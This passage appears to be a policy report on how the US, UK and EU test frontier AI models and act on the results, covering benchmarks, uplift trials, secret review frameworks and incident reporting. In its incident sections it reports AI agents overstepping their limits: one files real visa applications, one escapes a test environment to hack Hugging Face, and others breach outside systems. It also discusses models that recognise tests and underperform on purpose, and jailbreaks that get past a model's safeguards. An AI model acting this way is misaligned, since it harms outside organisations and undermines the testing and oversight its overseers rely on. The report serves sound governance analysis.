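UK AISI is much better funded than CAISI. In 2025 its website listed funding of £66 million a year (nearly $90 million) and more than 100 technical staff, which is close to what IFP wants for CAISI. US federal spending is roughly four times British public spending, so if the US devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does, it would spend about $350 million a year, more than 20 times CAISI's budget. IFP calculates this figure as $850 million, which looks too high.

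The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission, a headcount similar to UK AISI's. But its staff include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and they promote AI as well as supervise it. For technical work, the office relies more on outsiders. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also receives the safety reports that developers write under the EU's code of practice, so much of its work is checking tests that others have run.

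### Reading the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. The main finding was that the model lagged about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with three American models on nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
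|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

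DeepSeek's own report had put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro nearly matched the American models on science and mathematics, but fell well behind on the puzzles and PortBench, whose questions aren't public. The public questions may have been in its training data, or they may now be too easy to separate good models from excellent ones. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it didn't pick them because a Chinese model did badly on them.

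To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The lag is eight months because V4 Pro's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

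This result could help an official plan for the spread of AI, because it shows that anyone can now download a model about as capable as one at the frontier the previous summer. But the eight-month lag could mislead her about how long hospitals have to patch their systems, because hacking makes up only a fifth of the overall score. When CAISI tested the next leading Chinese model, it compared hacking and overall ability separately. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. A patching plan based on the overall lag would have been two months late.

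The hacking result for V4 Pro is also one of the less certain ones. CAISI ran only some of the challenges and estimated the rest from the model's other results. It capped the computing that the model could use on each challenge, and an attacker with more money could let the model work for longer.

The result is even less informative about trade policy, because the test doesn't show how large the lag would have been without restrictions on selling chips to China. A supporter of the restrictions could argue that the eight-month lag shows they work, and an opponent could argue that eight months is too small a benefit.

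The evaluation's price comparison is useful to an agency choosing a cheap model. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. But the evaluation covers only ability and cost, with no results on whether an outsider could hijack the model. Budd notes that CAISI had found significant security vulnerabilities in earlier DeepSeek models. An agency that handles private data would need a hijacking test before buying the model.

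### What followed from a British test

UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 showed officials that the advance in hacking they had seen in Mythos Preview wasn't confined to one company. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute used 95 short tasks at four difficulty levels to test skills such as breaking encryption and attacking websites. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the hardest tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish one task that might take an expert 12 hours.

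GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Neither difference is large enough to show which model is better, and AISI had itself reported in April that Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level challenges. No model completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial control systems.

In its July trends report, UK AISI wrote that these were among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and that they prompted international warnings. Warnings were a sensible response because if several companies' models can break into weakly defended networks, their owners need to patch those networks whatever happens to any one model. It is harder to trace a restriction, a purchase or a budget to the GPT-5.5 test.

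The American government doesn't seem to have given much weight to UK AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 was about equal to Mythos Preview. During the Fable dispute in June, an administration official said other companies' models weren't national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. Mythos 5 was newer than Mythos Preview and may have been better, but officials needed to show that, and they didn't do so publicly.

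### Measuring uplift

None of these tests measures uplift. In November, NIST released a draft guide, Special Publication 2400-801, to help evaluators measure it, but the guide won't be final until after the comment period ends in February 2027. Until it is final, two agencies could measure uplift in different ways and get results that an official can't compare.

Evaluators can measure how much a model helps people with a task by subtracting the success rate of people without the model from that of people with it. The subtraction is easy, but choosing the groups and the task is harder. An amateur may gain more from a model than an expert does, or may be unable to use its advice at all. If both groups can search the web, the difference measures what the model adds to a search engine. But attackers can now download capable open-weight models, so a test used to decide whether to restrict a new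 model should probably give the comparison group access to them. Evaluators must also decide whether to switch off the safeguards and which harmless task can stand in for a dangerous one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial from February 2026, shows how much work it takes to test AI models. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave about half of them access to AI models and the internet, and the rest access to the internet only. Participants then worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic code.

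Only 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core set of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better at most individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, but even that difference could be due to chance.

This result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, whatever the models scored on biology quizzes. But they may still have helped. There were so few successes that the result is consistent with AI raising the completion rate by up to about six percentage points, which would nearly double it. The researchers would have needed more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

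The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and its results came out about six months later, in the same month as Opus 4.6. An official deciding about Opus 4.6 would have been relying on a trial of much older models. A larger trial would have been more precise, but its results would probably have come even later. Trials like this are therefore more useful for checking whether quick tests predict what people can do than for approving a particular model. If a model that scores very well on quizzes barely helps a novice in the laboratory, officials should lower their estimate of the danger from the next model with the same quiz scores, at least until somebody repeats the trial.

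### Late tests, evasive models and low pay

The short tests are much faster than this, but they still come out after the model does.

| Model | Release | Published assessment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 8 July | 22 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 23 July | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 17 September | 34 days |

CAISI and UK AISI published their Kimi K3 result four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights, but they gave up some breadth to do it. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only a few tests, and its overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, gave testers more time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 still came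 out about 20 days after that delay ended.

Tests of the best closed models can warn officials about capabilities that anyone will soon be able to download. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, and the institute's own estimates suggested that open-weight models would catch up within several months. In August, GLM-5.3 came close. Officials can use such warnings to plan a defence, even if the later test of the open model comes too late to stop anything.

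Models that recognise when they are being tested are a more serious problem, because they may hold back and so look safer than they are. An official should therefore trust a model's success at a task more than its failure. A model that breaks into a simulated network clearly can do so, but one that fails may lack the ability, may not have been trying, or may have been tested with the wrong software or too little computing power. Testers can reduce the doubt by trying many set-ups and reading the transcripts, which again takes staff.

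Governments also need developers to cooperate. Nextgov reports that CAISI's testing depends on developers sharing information. The agreements are voluntary and say only that developers "may" supply versions without safeguards, so a company that fell out with the government could offer less access while keeping its agreement. This reliance on developers makes it easier for CAISI to test a Chinese open-weight model than an American closed one.

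Low pay makes it hard for governments to hire people who can test AI models. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* gives the top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale as $195,200, or $250,600 with bonuses. Median pay for software engineers at AI companies is more than $500,000. Researchers who join the government may also have to sell most of their shares in AI companies. The institute, a think tank close to the administration, suggests special hiring powers and part-time posts.

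Pay isn't the only thing that attracts technologists to government. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the US Tech Force, a federal fellowship for technologists, in its first month. But few of them are likely to be able to build a new test for a frontier model, and fellows leave after a year or two. UK AISI may be a better guide to whom governments can recruit, as it has hired more than 100 technical staff on a government budget.

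### Who should do the testing?

Executive Order 14409 assigns the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to run the classified cyber benchmark. It doesn't give CAISI a leading role, and it lets the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

The NSA is well suited to testing AI models. It has secure computers and skilled hackers, and it knows what foreign attackers can already do. That knowledge would help it judge how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers have, which was the central question in the Fable dispute. CAISI's staff can compare one model with another, but they may not know what a foreign intelligence service keeps secret.

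However, a hospital's head of security can't act on a classified score, and a developer can't fix a flaw that nobody will describe to it. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a new method secret. Outsiders found mistakes in the CVSS scores, but they couldn't easily find them in classified ones.

A civilian body can publish its methods and let others check them. Budd, a Republican, argues that CAISI has earned the trust of the leading AI companies and helps researchers outside government, and he wants it to work alongside the NSA. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) also argues that CAISI has the right focus but lacks capacity. Congress has never established CAISI in law, which is a weakness because a commerce secretary can rename it, change its mission or close it. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to authorise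 it.

Moving its senior staff to the White House could help or harm. Test results would reach decision-makers sooner, and a White House official told The Information that there had been coordination problems. But anyone who wants to restrict or spare a company's model shouldn't also manage the people who test it. This conflict is plausible, because the administration was already in a public dispute with Anthropic when it acted against Fable.

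Private testers can pay more, and they are good at general tests of ability. IFP would leave most of that work to industry and have the government concentrate on national security. But private testers often work for or compete with the companies whose models they test.

Three groups tested GLM-5.3 separately, which allows a small comparison. CAISI's assessment came first, on 17 September, and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a rival model and has an interest in making open-weight ones look dangerous. At the end of October, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3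 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

The government's testers were the fastest of the three, despite their budget. The other groups' results make theirs more convincing, because Anthropic's commercial interest can't explain why CAISI and Irregular reached similar conclusions. An official deciding about a closed American model can seldom compare results this way. She could do so only if the developer let several groups test the model and at least some of them could publish their findings.

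## Who decides once the test results are in?

A government can learn a great deal about a model and still have no official responsible for acting on what it learns. In the United States, the director of the NSA can designate a model as unusually good at hacking, but the designation gives nobody the power to keep the model off the market. The European Commission has had that power since August 2026 but, as far as the public record shows, has only asked companies for information. Britain's testers can only advise. US federal agencies can simply refuse to buy a model.

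| | US voluntary review | EU AI Act | UK advice | US federal buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The NSA and CAISI | Developers, then the AI Office or experts it appoints | AISI | CAISI, in support of the buyer |
| Who decides | The NSA's director on designation, nobody on release | The European Commission | Ministers, agencies and network owners | The General Services Administration and the agencies that buy |
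| What triggers action | A result above a classified threshold | A suspected breach of the Act or a serious risk | Nothing fixed in advance | A planned purchase |
| What they can order | Nothing | Fixes, limits on access, withdrawal, fines | Nothing | Nothing, but they can refuse to buy |
| What is public | The executive order, but not the framework or threshold | The law and the code of practice, but little about cases | Many test results | Little so far |
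| Who can appeal | Nobody, under the order | The developer, in the EU's courts | There is no order to appeal | Losing bidders, in some cases |

The table leaves out the export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic in June, because that was an emergency measure with no published procedure.

### How the American review works

The White House set up the review in section 3 of Executive Order 14409. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, ruling on each model, or both.

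Taking part is voluntary for developers. A developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials. The government's access period may therefore end well before the public gets the model. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered three days would still be taking part.

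Thirty days is enough for automated hacking tests, since CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models within one to five weeks of release. It is far too short for a trial that measures how much a model helps real people.

Section 3 has no provision for a bad result. It also rules out any reading that would authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release. If the NSA found that a model could break into most hospitals, officials could ask the developer to delay release, but they would need another law to require it.

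Designation could do more for defenders. The order tells CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also tells the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that checks newly found software flaws and coordinates the patches. In July, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share such findings, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The obvious next step after confirming a flaw is to patch it, so this part of the order connects findings to action better than the part about models.

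The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, lists three ways the review could miss a dangerous model: the developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

### The unpublished framework

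Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites reports that the framework covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the government's briefing told the magazine that officials had not clearly defined the last two terms. Only a handful of companies attended. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer government-approved closed models.

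If those reports are right, the review leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Z.ai was unlikely to volunteer GLM-5.3 for an NSA test anyway. But an American company planning to release an equally capable open model would have no way to get it tested under the framework, even though testing before release would be most valuable for such a model.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The threshold itself could reasonably stay secret, because developers who knew the exact tasks could train a model to score just below it, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities worry the NSA. But those reasons don't justify hiding the procedure, since officials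 could publish who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can contest it without revealing any test questions.

On 1 September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the rules. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the suit seeks to enforce a freedom of information request for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. The defendants are the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

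Winning the suit would let outsiders read the rules, but it wouldn't let a company challenge a decision made under them. The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Heath argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), four days before the Fable shutdown, that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

The secrecy also affects allies. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI, which helped test Fable's safeguards before the model's release, might not be able to do the same for the next model.

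### GPT-5.6 and the licensing question

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. It told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses these events to argue that the review is voluntary in name only, because every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

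The think tank's reading is plausible, though it regularly criticizes the administration. OpenAI agreed to the delay two weeks after officials forced a competitor's model offline. Still, one company's consent doesn't prove that officials would have punished a refusal. OpenAI may also have wanted a cautious launch, or good relations with a large customer. The question would be settled if a developer turned down such a request, released its model and suffered no consequences.

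The public record doesn't show who made the request, which test prompted it, or what changed in the 12 days before the approval. The framework didn't exist yet, so officials made both of the summer's major release decisions, on Fable and GPT-5.6, outside the procedure the president had ordered.

### What the accord and the task force can do

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

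1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Test results under the accord go to a company's own board. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". An outside auditor might still make a difference, since directors who have received a bad finding in writing will struggle to claim later that they didn't know. Consumer law might also give the promises some force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public. A company that signed the accord and then skipped its audits could be at risk, though nobody has tried to enforce the accord this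 way.

Five days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

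The task force first acted after an incident involving an Anthropic model in testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The task force then told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

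The task force has named no penalty or law to back this up, though it sounds like an order. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day clock that runs out on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at the meeting the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

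The task force gets its influence from its members' other jobs. Ferguson can open an FTC case and Michael can advise the Pentagon against using a supplier, while the task force itself can mostly just coordinate. This arrangement could fix one of June's problems, the confusion over which agency had assessed the danger. But a company that receives a request from the task force can't easily tell whether a coordinator, a regulator or a customer is asking.

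### The European Union

The EU's powers are much clearer. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

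Under the AI Act, the AI Office first asks the developer for documents. If they aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office suspects a serious risk at EU level, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

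A scientific panel of independent experts can start the process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the EU AI Act. The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and it must give facts and reasons. Nobody has to act on the alert, but it gives outside scientists a formal way to bring a finding to an official who can. Neither the American nor the British system has an equivalent.

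According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Citing Euronews, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says the requests concern two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

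*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the OpenAI case as an investigation. No evaluation, restriction or fine appears in the public record so far. The scientific panel doesn't seem to have been involved either, since the requests followed from the companies' own disclosures.

It is also doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the hack at all. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", which it defines as those that lead to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding.

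The EU has a full set of powers but has almost never used them. Both known cases began with something a model had already done. We don't yet know whether the Commission would restrict a model because of a test result alone, before anyone was harmed. The developer would have a strong incentive to challenge that decision.

### Britain's advisory route

UK AISI cannot block a model, so its findings matter only if somebody else acts on them. It is part of a government department and can take its findings directly to ministers. It also works with NCSC, whose advice network operators listen to.

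The joint guidance from AISI and NCSC on using frontier AI for cyber defence is the best documented example. It combined what AISI had learned from testing models with NCSC's knowledge of what defenders needed. A hospital's head of security could act on it without seeing any classified results. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its harder simulated network, and NCSC warned all organisations of a "major step change" in AI's offensive abilities. The timing doesn't prove that the test prompted the warning, but the two bodies were at least telling the public the same thing.

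The advice ministers receive is harder to trace. A minister may have changed a budget or called a company because of an AISI briefing, and outsiders would probably never know.

AISI's lack of power has one advantage, which is that a developer that lets it test an unreleased model isn't giving evidence to an agency that can forbid the release. The disadvantage is that if a developer ignores a bad result, AISI can publish its finding or tell a minister, but both may come too late to stop the release.

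### Testing for federal buyers

Test results have a more limited role under CAISI's agreement to support the US General Services Administration (GSA). CAISI does the testing, GSA decides what to offer on the shared federal platform USAi, and each agency decides what to use.

A buyer needs far less evidence than a regulator. Officials should be able to show that a model is dangerous before they restrict it for everyone, but they can leave it off a shared platform just because they prefer another one. Wrongly leaving a model off also does less harm, because the public can still use it and GSA can add it later. Under ordinary federal purchasing rules, a losing bidder can protest, though a vendor that GSA leaves off the platform might not qualify to do so.

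Tests need to cover how an agency plans to use the model it is buying. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro lacked the hijacking test that an agency with private records would need. Refusing to buy a model doesn't stop attackers from using it, but it can improve the product for other customers if the vendor fixes a flaw to win the government's business.

Officials can also base purchasing decisions on considerations that have little to do with test results. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March in a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. If the General Services Administration published the evaluation behind each refusal to buy a model, vendors and Congress could tell whether the decision was based on safety or politics.

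### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer's review, each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what the regulator would have to know before a model came out.

| Proposal | Who would decide | On what evidence |
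|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A Commerce regulator, which could block a dangerous model | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards to judge them by |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A Commerce regulator, which would have to approve an advanced model before release | Evaluations before release |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | A Commerce regulator, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Evaluations, including the work of government evaluators placed inside AI companies |

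The MONITOR Act would require a regulator to approve models before release, so an ambiguous test result could prevent a model's release, whereas a regulator that can only block models would probably let it through. Because tests are so often ambiguous, this difference may matter more than any threshold. The Act would also make a small testing staff a bottleneck for the whole industry.

Evaluators inside companies could observe what no outside test shows, such as how a model behaves during training. They might also adopt the company's point of view, as resident inspectors in other industries sometimes have. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and open-weight models could catch up with today's frontier more than once in that time.

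### Should the testers also decide?

Only Britain clearly separates testing from regulation. The NSA will both test models and decide whether they are covered, and the EU's AI Office combines testing with enforcement. All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI.

When the same body runs the tests and makes the decision, its testers know what decision is coming and can choose the right test. In June, a tester who had to sign the order herself would have had good reason to check how much of Mythos's ability Amazon's bypass unlocked. A joint body is also faster, and it can't blame a bad decision on somebody else's report.

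The main danger is that an agency's decisions start to shape its findings. An agency has a reason to overlook flaws in a model it has already cleared, and to find them if it wants to restrict the company. Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation in 1974 partly for this reason. The board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, and regulators decide whether to follow them. This separation lets the board criticise regulators, which it often does.

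Developers may also share less with a body that can punish them. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use a candid incident report to show what a company knew and when. Suppose a company finds a serious jailbreak in a model that would cost it $200 million to withdraw (the figures here are invented). If it tells the government, there is a 20% chance that officials order a withdrawal, so reporting costs $40 million on average. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that someone else finds the jailbreak, in which case officials are certain to order a withdrawal. Keeping quiet therefore costs $20 million on average, so a company that considered only money would not report the jailbreak.

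A $300 million fine for concealment would raise the average cost of staying silent to $50 million, making reporting cheaper. A promise of leniency that cut the chance of withdrawal after a report to 5% would also make reporting cheaper, by lowering its average cost to $10 million. But such leniency would make officials less likely to act on what they learn, which defeats much of the purpose of telling them.

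Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power over their licences and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The scheme works because pilots fear the penalty, which the regulator can waive while still fixing the hazard. An AI company may fear having to withdraw a dangerous model, which is the surest remedy, and immunity from fines would not remove that fear.

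The task force seems to be moving towards leniency. In November it urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. That summary describes relief for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's account, describes relief for the AI companies themselves. This matters because a hospital that reports an attack is a victim, while a developer that reports a rogue model may be at fault. Under either account, the task force is only advising agencies. Developers would also report through a system built by Michael, a senior official in the department that blacklisted Anthropic.

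The past few months suggest that fear of enforcement isn't the main obstacle to reporting AI incidents. No federal law clearly requires American companies to report them. Yet OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked. But Anthropic, which had faced the harshest enforcement, reported the visa applications itself. That counts against the simple worry that enforcement makes companies hide incidents, though it doesn't prove that enforcement encourages candour, because Anthropic had promised closer cooperation to get its models back.

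GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* concludes that current rules don't reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated. California has a reporting law, but officials there said the Hugging Face hack fell below its threshold. Requiring such incidents to be reported, with a real penalty for failing to do so, would probably do more than promising leniency.

Testers and deciders should be more separate when a company can do less about a wrong decision. The EU can combine the two roles because its rules are public and its courts can overturn a fine. The American review has a secret threshold, an unpublished framework and no right of appeal, so an error by the NSA could go unnoticed. In the US, a civilian tester such as CAISI should write its own finding, and a different official should have to answer it in writing by a fixed date. The finding could have a classified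 annex. The official would have to explain any decision to restrict a model that the testers considered no worse than its competitors, or to leave unrestricted one that they considered dangerous.

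## Does using AI models improve officials' judgement of risk?

Nobody seems to have measured whether officials who use an AI assistant judge AI risks more accurately than colleagues who don't, though most who try one like it and think it saves them time. Using AI models is one obvious way to learn what they can do, and officials must understand a tester's finding before they can answer it in writing. Crisis exercises, in which officials respond to an invented emergency, have the best record so far, mainly because they reveal which plans and information a government lacks.

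| Experience | What it could teach about risk | What it can't teach |
|---|---|---|
| Using an assistant every day | How often a model makes mistakes in familiar work, and how easy they are to miss | Whether a model could help someone attack a network or make a weapon |
| Watching a demonstration | That a model can do something at least once | How often it succeeds, or how much it adds to existing tools |
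| Testing a model oneself | How often it succeeds at a chosen task, compared with an alternative | What unreleased models can do, or what attackers intend |
| Taking part in a crisis exercise | Which powers, plans and information would be missing in an emergency | How likely the emergency is |

### Everyday use of an assistant

The best evidence on everyday use comes from the UK, where government departments began large trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, in autumn 2024. The largest trial gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, but this figure comes from a survey in which 7,115 users estimated their own savings, and the trial had no comparison group. The ministerial statement in UK Parliament's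 *AI in Government* (2025) nevertheless called the methodology "robust".

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) uses a more careful method. It compares 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues without licences, adjusting for differences such as job type and enthusiasm for AI, and estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. This figure also relies on staff's own reports, and the licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, so enthusiasm could still explain part of the difference.

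A third department, the Department for Business and Trade, gave about 30% of its 1,000 M365 Copilot licences to randomly chosen staff and the rest to volunteers. The department's *Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports small time savings on most tasks but no robust evidence that these savings made staff more productive, although the evaluators collected little data on productivity.

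These trials measured time saved and satisfaction, not judgement of risk. The most relevant result comes from a Department for Business and Trade survey that asked about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Of the 300 people who answered the survey, 22% said they had come across one and 43% said they hadn't. The others were unsure, hadn't used Copilot or skipped the question.

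Some of the 43% may have missed the mistakes. Others may have had few to find. Staff who used Copilot only to polish their own emails told interviewers they hadn't seen any. An official's impression of how reliable AI is therefore depends partly on her job. In the 20,000-person trial, policy staff found that Copilot struggled with nuance and conflicting sources, both of which are common in risk assessments.

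Officials who use AI also tend to be more optimistic about it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries. About 75% of AI users were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with less than 40% of non-users. But more than 70% of both groups worried about security and privacy, so most users still saw risks.

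The survey can't show whether using AI makes people optimistic or optimistic people choose to use it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, addressed this with an experiment on 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. Using generative AI gave people a more positive view of the technology and didn't make them feel more at risk themselves. It also increased their support for progressive social policy. This may be because people wanted to protect others from disruption even if they expected to benefit themselves, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government*.

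This experiment is the best evidence that using AI models changes people's beliefs, but the participants weren't officials, and it took place in mid-2023, when ChatGPT was still new. It also didn't test whether the more positive view was more accurate.

There is less evidence from the United States. A survey reported by the Hoover Institution found that one in four public employees used generative AI for work. GSA and CAISI plan to test models in real federal work on the shared platform USAi, but their announcement includes no results on what staff have learned from using it.

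### Demonstrations to legislators

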